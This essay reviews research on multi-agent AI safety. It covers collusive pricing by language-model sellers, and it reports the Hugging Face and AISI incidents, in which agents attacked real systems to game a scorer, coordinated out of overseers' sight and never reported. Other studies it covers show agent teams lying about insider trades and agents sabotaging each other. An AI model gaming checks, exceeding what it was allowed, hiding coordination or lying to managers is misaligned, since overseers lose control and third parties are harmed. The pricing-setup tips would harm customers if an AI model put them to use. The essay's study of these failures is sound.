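| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
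| Five patient models | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory. A short-sighted seller has less reason to resist a quick gain, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices. The result for three sellers is less expected, since under the simple condition an extra seller should make collusion harder, though the three models did take longer to settle on a price. Differences in size didn't help customers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

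Some evidence from real markets supports this. Keppo's team cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This pattern suggests collusion, because software that simply set better prices could raise a station's margins even if its competitors hadn't adopted it.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how a firm sets up its model. When Bichler and colleagues showed language models the full history of both sellers' prices and asked for one price each round, the models kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When each of the two sellers' models instead saw only a summary of its own profits and chose a set of probabilities for its next 25 prices, the sellers moved towards competitive prices.

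When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, one seller sometimes kept returning to a high price while the other stayed just below it. Both could charge more than cost, although prices never settled. The researchers avoid calling this collusion because the word has a specific meaning in competition law. They conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm uses a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

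### Collusion within a team

Collusion can occur among agents that are supposed to work together, as well as among competing sellers. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies small groups of agents that might favour themselves over the rest of their team. In one task, agents discuss a list of software jobs, and each then chooses one that suits its skills. The researchers can calculate how much better each agent could have done by choosing differently. Two agents have an advantage if they come closer to their best possible results than their teammates do to theirs. A language model separately rates the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

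The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it. Across 19 models, each tested from ten starting points, the average collusion rating was 0.51 points higher than for teams without a private channel. The average advantage did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, but nine or ten would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant advantage when the researchers extended its test to 50 starting points, but they had picked it because its first result was high.

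The messages may also be more innocent than the term "unprompted collusion" suggests. In a published example, one agent takes a job that suits it and advises the other to choose another so that they don't duplicate work, which is what good teammates should do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 of the 19 models showed an increased advantage, so most of them could collude when asked.

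The team also tested two defences, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims so that false information couldn't spread, and each reduced collusion. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same environments to study how to collude more effectively, and say they published the defences alongside the environments for that reason.

### What a firm learns and what an authority learns

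A firm that wants high prices can find practical advice in this research. Without much difficulty or expense, it could leave out the reminder about undercutting, show its model the competitors' full price history, and ask for a single price each round.

The advice works only if the competitors' agents cooperate. When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two sets of instructions compete, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more than the profit-focused one. A firm that was the only one to follow the advice could therefore lose business to a cheaper rival. A software company that supplies several competitors is better placed to use the advice, because it can set up all their agents the same way.

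Firms may also discover profitable instructions without reading any papers or intending to collude, by trying several and keeping the one that earns most. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said no. A cautious merchant could get the same assurance and still end up overcharging its customers.

A competition authority usually can't experiment with a firm's prices in this way, so published research is more valuable to it. From this research, the authority learns to ask what data a pricing agent receives and to test how the agent responds to a price cut. It also learns which remedies might work. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting data-sharing between competitors, encouraging a variety of algorithms, and checking whether a merger would give firms more similar pricing goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*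 (2026) looks for further remedies in the methods people already use against human collusion.

Language models learn from public text, and Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published papers and court documents about collusion, including their own work, could make future models more inclined to set collusive prices. Nobody has shown that this happens. For now, publication probably helps authorities more than firms, since firms can learn much of the same information from their own sales.

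### Competition law and enforcement

Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices, but a firm that sets a high price independently usually breaks no law. The law is therefore hard to apply to agents that reach collusive prices without an agreement. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases could be very difficult to prosecute because firms might not know what strategy their algorithm had learned. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to an agent, or to tell whether agents have explicitly agreed.

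Enforcers are aware of the problem. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior official at the US Department of Justice who warned in 2025 of fully automated cartels. In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad, then in charge of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said that a company must understand how its pricing technology works and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Fish's team has presented its work at a seminar run by the European Commission's competition department.

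The experiments' influence on any particular case or law is harder to show. Keppo and colleagues say that their results on unequal data support the theory behind the Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. That doesn't show that the department relied on such research. The case was also about competitors coordinating by sharing information, so it doesn't settle what to do about agents that learn separately to keep prices high.

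Glad's position could still apply to those agents, because it makes the firm responsible for knowing what its software does. A firm could start by running its pricing agent against a copy of that agent, then against a different algorithm, and checking whether prices stay above the competitive level.

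## Unsanctioned coordination among agents trained to work together

A pricing cartel harms customers but still benefits the firms that run the agents. Agents that cooperate well might also cooperate against the people who run them, or leave people out altogether. Critch's warning about machines cooperating to the exclusion of humans was about a gradual loss of influence. He thought that machines that cooperate better and faster than people might eventually replace them entirely. No agent has to disobey for this to happen. A company whose purchasing agent settles orders with suppliers' agents in seconds has a reason to stop waiting for its human buyers, and so do its competitors.

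Disobedient agents would be a more immediate problem, because developers rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems.

### AI systems that check one another

Developers run more agents than people could supervise, so they leave much of the checking to other models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a second model can review risky actions in Codex, the company's coding tool, before the agent takes them. The company also runs automated monitors that look for signs of deception or cheating in agents' written reasoning.

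Suppose a checker misses one in ten of an agent's harmful actions. Two checkers whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss only one in a hundred. If the second is a copy of the first, it may make the same mistakes, and the pair could still miss one in ten. Checkers that colluded with the agent could let every harmful action through.

Copies of a model tend to act alike even without agreeing to. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

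### When each agent accepts correction but the group does not

Supervision also depends on agents accepting correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) follows Soares and colleagues in defining a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed.

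*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are each corrigible alone can be incorrigible as a group. The paper starts from the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once or let a person decide whether to stop it. An agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let them decide.

An invented example shows how a second agent can change this. An agent buys parts for a factory, and a seller offers a batch that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4 to the factory. Only the manager can tell which. Buying at once is worth 3 on average. Asking first is worth 5 on average, because the manager approves the good batches and stops the bad ones, so the agent asks.

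Now suppose another factory's agent wants the same batch, which is either good for both factories or bad for both. Asking takes time, so an agent that buys at once beats one that asks. If both agents do the same thing, each has an even chance of getting a batch that is still for sale. The average payoffs are:

| | Other asks | Other buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| **Buy at once** | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

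Each agent now does better by buying immediately, whatever the other does, so neither asks its manager first. Both managers lose the chance to stop a bad purchase, even though each agent is trying only to benefit its own factory and would have asked if it had been the only buyer.

The agents in this example face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the problem is that they cooperate too little. If both could commit to asking first, both factories would gain and both managers would keep control, so the example supports research on cooperation. But cooperation can also cause people to lose control. Two agents might each accept being switched off but also have instructions to keep the team's services running. If someone switches one off, the other restarts it, so nobody can shut them down one at a time, even though neither resists its own shutdown.

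Some theorists have looked for designs that avoid this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives obedience and limits on side effects strict priority over an agent's task. It also proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded when such an agent creates further agents, given limits on errors in learning and planning. It is less clear how much this would help two factories that bought their agents from different suppliers. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. In one version an agent faces an adversary, and they work out what the agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to stay corrigible. A developer would then have to find out whether a language model holds those beliefs, which is hard.

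Anderson argues that other safety properties fail to carry over. For example, a monitor that reads one agent's record at a time may find nothing wrong with any part of a harmful project that several agents have divided among themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In two incidents in July 2026, agents coordinated without being asked to. Both happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not game-theory experiments. In these evaluations, testers give agents hacking tasks to find out how capable they are.

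OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an independent account of the incident by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

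On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some were given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. One of these agents posted a request for help where others could find it, and this grew into an unsanctioned message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

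The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing.

The agents were well organised, though not perfectly. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

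Peers could also overcome an agent's hesitation. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner, asked the others to consent or veto, and received a veto. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

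None of the agents told OpenAI, not even those that refused to join in. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that even considered telling it. Anyone who hopes that agents will report each other's misconduct should find this more discouraging than the number that joined in.

Anderson thinks groups like this will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members have. Agents with ambitious goals get stuck and look for help, while those with modest goals can usually manage alone. Within a group, agents whose goals require more influence have more reason to spread those goals. If operators keep breaking up such groups, only the persistent and covert ones will survive. He admits that the incident is mixed evidence for this. The agents looked for each other after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their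 board after OpenAI wiped an earlier one without understanding what it was. But their goal was still to pass a test.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say these agents were often unreliable. They found small-scale tampering in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. It found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated scorer.

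### Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar on a smaller scale in its *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

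In the worst case, a single agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In a more modest form of coordination, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh Mythos 5 agent would misbehave.

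AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. That explains part of the behaviour, but agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Did subagent training cause it?

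OpenAI trains its frontier models to split a large job among a few subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. The company reviewed past training and found rare cases in which agents without this tool had improvised ways to communicate. It believes agents first did this by generalising from training in which collaboration was useful. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models to work as subagents under an orchestrator was an important reason they defer to other agents.

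The timing fits the first claim. OpenAI dates the first known message to 12 May, during a training run, almost two months before the evaluation. In a run that contributed to the research model, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat. Perhaps agents had already learned to communicate without authorisation, and this run taught them to benefit more from it.

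The evidence on deference is weaker. Agents that all want to beat the same scorer have good reason to follow a competent organiser, whatever their training. That could also explain the "GO" message and the long chains of assignments, which look like the conduct of a trained subordinate. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 participants were therefore not a representative sample of how OpenAI's models respond to a peer.

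Ordinary reward training could also produce the habit without subagent training. If an agent leaves a note for itself and another agent finds it and does better on its task, training strengthens whatever led to the better result. OpenAI says that training did reinforce improvised collaboration once it had appeared. Anderson would find it more worrying if agents had learned to collaborate as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. That cause would be harder to remove, because developers can change how they train subagents but still have to reward success.

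Whether the models acted on what training had taught them depended a great deal on their surroundings, including the tests themselves. The tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during such tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

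Mythos 5 is a useful comparison because another company trained it. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but Anthropic would have to confirm that before anyone could conclude much from the resemblance.

Nobody has published a comparison between models with and without subagent training, and the independent investigators didn't examine training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one on subagent work and the other on an equal amount of solo work, then giving both impossible tasks in a sealed simulation, along with a note that appears to come from another agent. Until someone does this, subagent training is a plausible explanation for why the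 agents looked for each other, but a less convincing one for the attack.

### What coordination adds at equal cost

A group of agents is more dangerous than the same number of separate agents only if coordination helps them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it did in July, because the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Anthropic tested this more directly by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It compared 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

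The coordinated agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with the same 6.5 million tokens.

Finding three times as many flaws for the same money is weaker evidence for coordination than it sounds, because about half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within those parts, the group found about 32 flaws and the independent agents found 21, which Anthropic calls comparable. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found 9 that the much larger group effort missed.

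The advantage may therefore have come more from letting the agents choose where to search than from letting them talk. Anthropic expects this to change, because its coordinated agents built their own tools and began to specialise. Anderson adds that a real attack probably benefits more from coordination than a search for flaws does. Agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and they can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

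### Whose research is implicated?

OpenAI doesn't mention training its agents on social dilemmas or bargaining games. It blames commercial training, in which agents share a single goal and gain by helping each other. The incident therefore supports Critch's warning about company fleets, but it doesn't show that academic work on games contributed. OpenAI's training could have drawn on a published method, but no evidence of this has emerged.

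If anything, the agents lacked a skill that mixed-motive games could teach. An agent that has only worked with teammates has had little reason to check whether a message comes from someone entitled to give it orders. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with. It is building training environments, themselves simulations of strategic interaction, that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

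Unsanctioned coordination is easier to blame on too little testing than on too much research. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. Yet according to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

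More research alone would not have been enough, though. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled the outage that the agents caused in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI also had monitors for agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

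### Training agents not to collude

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to stop colluding. The agents manage a simulated investment portfolio and receive a tip about a coming merger, which they cannot legally use. No instruction tells them to trade on the tip or to hide it. After a trade, the agent has to explain it to a manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. The researchers compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a trade and a third decides. They tested seven open models, with 100 runs for each combination of model, instructions and pressure.

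They also fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The averages, as shares of all runs, were these:

| | Single agent | Team | Team after honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% | 37% |
| Still lied when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% | 30% |

Working in a team roughly doubled the misconduct, and honesty training brought it back to about where single agents had started. Teams lied more mainly because they traded more. Dividing the second row by the first shows that single agents that made the trade kept lying about it in 88 per cent of cases, and teams in 91 per cent. The agents in a team that traded may have conspired, and Onyame and colleagues did find shared cover stories. But the agent that decides may also treat a colleague's recommendation as a sign that someone has already checked the trade.

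Their own method, PACT, goes a step further. A small model trained for honesty acts as a teacher for a larger one, which writes its own answers. For each next word *v*, let *s*(*v*) be the probability that the student gives it and *t*(*v*) the probability that the teacher gives it. Training then reduces

Σ *s*(*v*) log(*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*))

Suppose the manager asks whether the agent knew, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the student gives it 10 per cent, the sum is about 1.76. It falls to about 0.51 when the student's probability reaches 50 per cent, and to zero when the two agree. The student writes the answers, so it gets this correction in the situations its own choices lead to.

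PACT cut persistent lying from 80 per cent of runs to 3 per cent in teams that were instructed to act ethically but faced a threat to the organisation's survival. This result is for one combination of instructions and pressure. The models were also small or fairly old, and another language model judged the results.

Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. He suspects this may be partly because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate. OpenAI has not yet published measurements for its training against unauthorised instructions. Honesty under questioning would not have been enough in July, when the agents wrote openly about what they were doing but OpenAI's monitors weren't there to read it.

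## What simulations reveal about multi-agent failures, and how far the results carry over

OpenAI learned what its agents would do together only because they found each other when they weren't supposed to. Researchers can also bring agents together on purpose in simulations, where failures such as overfishing a simulated lake do no real harm. This is the best argument for studying games between agents, but it holds only if agents fail together in ways they don't fail alone, and if their behaviour in a simulation has some bearing on their behaviour elsewhere.

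### Failures that a test of one agent misses

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete can collude. None of these failures can occur when an agent is tested alone.

In one Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Checking that often might be sensible for an agent that has the system to itself, so a tester who watched only one agent would have had little reason to object.

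Groups can also make worse judgments than their members would alone. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Carla, but each knows a different one of four good things about David. Every agent starts out preferring Carla by three points to one, although their combined knowledge favors David by four to three.

Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind with each model, about hiring, investments and property. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups of four agents chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of discussions, worse than tossing a coin. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent. A problem this small is easily solved by giving one agent all the facts.

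In a companion test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85. An agent needs to give more weight to a lone dissenter in the first test and less to an unreliable source in the second, so making it more or less trusting overall would help on one test and hurt on the other.

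Single agents and teams also differ in security. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to teams, and most of the team arrangements were more vulnerable to misuse than the single agent.

Not everyone thinks this calls for a different kind of safety research. In the comments on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, one reader argued that the prospect of many AI systems should worry people in governance but doesn't require alignment researchers to look beyond the single system. Ngo replied that someone could be confident that one system isn't working against them without being confident about a thousand copies working together. That is hard to dispute after July 2026. A weaker version of the reader's point still holds, since making each system safer may still be the best protection against a group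 of them causing harm.

Simulations also let researchers change one cause at a time. Nobody can rerun the attack on Hugging Face with solvable tasks and everything else unchanged, so OpenAI had to run tests to find out how much the agents' instructions and software had mattered.

### A lake that five agents share

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known experiment of this kind with language models, to test whether agents could manage a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

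If each agent takes ten tons a month, the catch is sustainable, because the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. The second month's catch of 60 tons leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Even a completely selfish agent should want to avoid that if it foresees the collapse and expects the others to hold back too.

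Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could share a resource without using it up. They tried 15 models in a simulated fishery and in two equivalent scenarios, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories on a river. Most of the models failed, and many groups used up everything in the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 per cent.

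When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly conversation for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. They also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. They describe this as universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the exact sustainable amount, which the agents otherwise had to work out for themselves, so the improvement may have come from help with the arithmetic rather than from moral reasoning.

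A third change added a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, but that is a difference of only three runs out of 15 and could be chance. The fall in the average catch, from 66 tons per agent to 35, is harder to attribute to chance. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Someone who runs a group of agents can apply these findings by letting the agents talk to each other, stating the safe limit instead of hoping the agents will calculate it, and testing the group with a selfish member before relying on it.

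GovSim also contains some evidence against the need for group tests. Piatti and colleagues asked each model, on its own, how much it would take in various situations. The share of sustainable answers a model gave explained 92 per cent of the variation in how long its groups survived. A simple test of one agent would therefore have predicted the ranking quite well, though not the effects of conversation or a newcomer. In the hiring problem, by contrast, a tester could learn almost nothing about the group from near-perfect scores alone.

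### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave newer models a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a round to survive, and an agent that runs out of savings is out for good. The agents can also govern themselves by proposing laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the game, and the group votes on it. A law that passes takes effect automatically and stays in force.

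Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each in every condition. The figures are the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Lake | Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plentiful | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Shrinking to 65 tons | No laws | 5.0% |
| Shrinking to 65 tons | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% |
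| Shrinking to 56 tons | No laws | 0.0% |
| Shrinking to 56 tons | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Shrinking to 56 tons | Laws, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Shrinking to 56 tons | Laws by one dictator | 15.0% |
| Shrinking to 56 tons | Laws, with a reserve of 100 tons | 27.5% |

These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, because an agent in the original GovSim couldn't starve. The improvement from 52.5 to 75 per cent is also uncertain, because it is a difference of only nine runs in 40 and is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

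The smallest lake holds 56 tons of fish and can supply 28 tons a round, which is enough for four agents but not five. A group could save itself by removing a member, and 17 per cent of all proposed laws would have expelled a particular agent, but only 1.6 per cent of those passed. A reserve made expulsion almost unnecessary, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with one kept all five members. Yet 29 of the 40 groups with a reserve still failed, even though the shortfall is only 7 tons a round and 100 tons would cover it for 14 rounds. These groups either didn't organise themselves to use the reserve or overfished anyway.

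Rehm then took one game's law that could expel an agent and changed when the expulsion would happen. When expulsion was immediate, the preview named the agent who would go, and 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when expulsion was put off until a later crisis and the preview named no one. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

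That finding could prevent harm well outside fisheries. Agents already review each other's code and policies, and a rule may have no effect until a certain condition is met, then have a large one. Such rules will look harmless to a checker that tests proposals only against present conditions. The checker should also test them against a simulated emergency and report who would lose.

Agents can also govern the lake by electing a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive propose a fishing policy each round, and the other agents voted. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group.

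That is encouraging, but Faulkner and colleagues also cite a simulation of a colony that has to maintain its shared systems, in which less altruistic leaders did better at keeping the group alive. The proposed explanation was that selfish leaders were better at coercing the others into contributing. The two games therefore support opposite choices of leader for a group of agents.

### Sanctions and learned norms

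A group without a leader can still enforce its rules if members reward and punish each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do this at their own expense. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so when all seven share one pool, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token it puts in. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but an agent would end up with more by keeping its tokens while the others contribute.

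Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward costs one token and gives the recipient one, while a punishment costs one token and takes away three. An agent that keeps its original 20 tokens while six others contribute gains about 15.4 tokens by not contributing. If each of the six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the others.

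Some of the results were these:

| Players | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |

In the experiment this one is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more than they rewarded, whereas Llama and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

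Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle with cooperation. The comparison between models fits that conclusion, but the three versions of o3-mini don't, because the model contributed more when it reasoned more. It also earned less, because at high effort it relied much more on punishment, which destroys tokens on both sides. Its high-effort earnings of 36.95 were below the 40 that everyone gets when nobody contributes or punishes. Extended reasoning also helped in Rehm's smallest lake. The better lesson is that a group can have too much enforcement as well as too little, so whoever gives agents the power to punish should also limit it. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest.

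Tests like this measure norms that a model already has. Ngo's fourth claim in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* is that training agents together could create better norms, because it allows safety techniques that training a single agent does not. His main example is work by Gillian Hadfield and others on agents that learn a group's norms. He also mentions assistance games, an idea from CHAI in which training is a game between a person and an AI system, so that the person can guide what the system learns.

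The idea is attractive because an agent can't learn to keep its word, or to object when others break theirs, without others to interact with. One reader of the post was unconvinced. He pointed out that most existing work merely examined how agents behave in social dilemmas, assuming this would reveal something important and specific to groups, and he wasn't sure anyone had looked hard enough to know whether it did.

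Five years later, there is still only a little evidence for Ngo's claim. Advantage Alignment, which needs a second learner to work, made language models cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. But when researchers tried to stop teams from trading on an inside tip, honesty training with no other agents involved removed nearly all of the extra misconduct that came from working in a team.

### Three agents in one codebase

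Anthropic based one experiment on something it had seen in actual use. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no indication that the others existed. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

Nobody had told the agents to compete, but they soon noticed that something was undoing their work, assumed it was deliberate, and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

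Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by locking the others out, all but one gave up, they all agreed on a truce, or the fight was still going on when time ran out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or ran out of time. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

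The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, one agent first won by force and then gave the others their access back. On a real server, the damage done in the meantime might be irreversible. Some Mythos 5 agents also settled the matter by holding a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust planned to suggest measures that looked neutral but favoured Rust. The contest was peaceful, but the losers abandoned what their users had asked for, so the three agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

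Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't naturally lead to coordination. Its results are slightly more favorable to intelligence than that, since Mythos 5 did best in the group decisions and nearly always made peace. But the company is right that a more skilled model isn't always more restrained, because the more capable models were also quicker to lock the others out.

Such a fight is fairly easy to prevent once someone has seen one. A company can assign each part of a codebase to one agent, block agents from changing each other's access, and tell them to stop and ask when something keeps reversing their changes. Few people would have thought of that last instruction before seeing three copies of a helpful assistant sabotage each other.

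### Sensitivity to wording and payoffs

These percentages may not hold in other settings. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. As an alternative to classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, it proposes studying specific properties of agents, some of which can be observed in a single agent and others only when agents interact.

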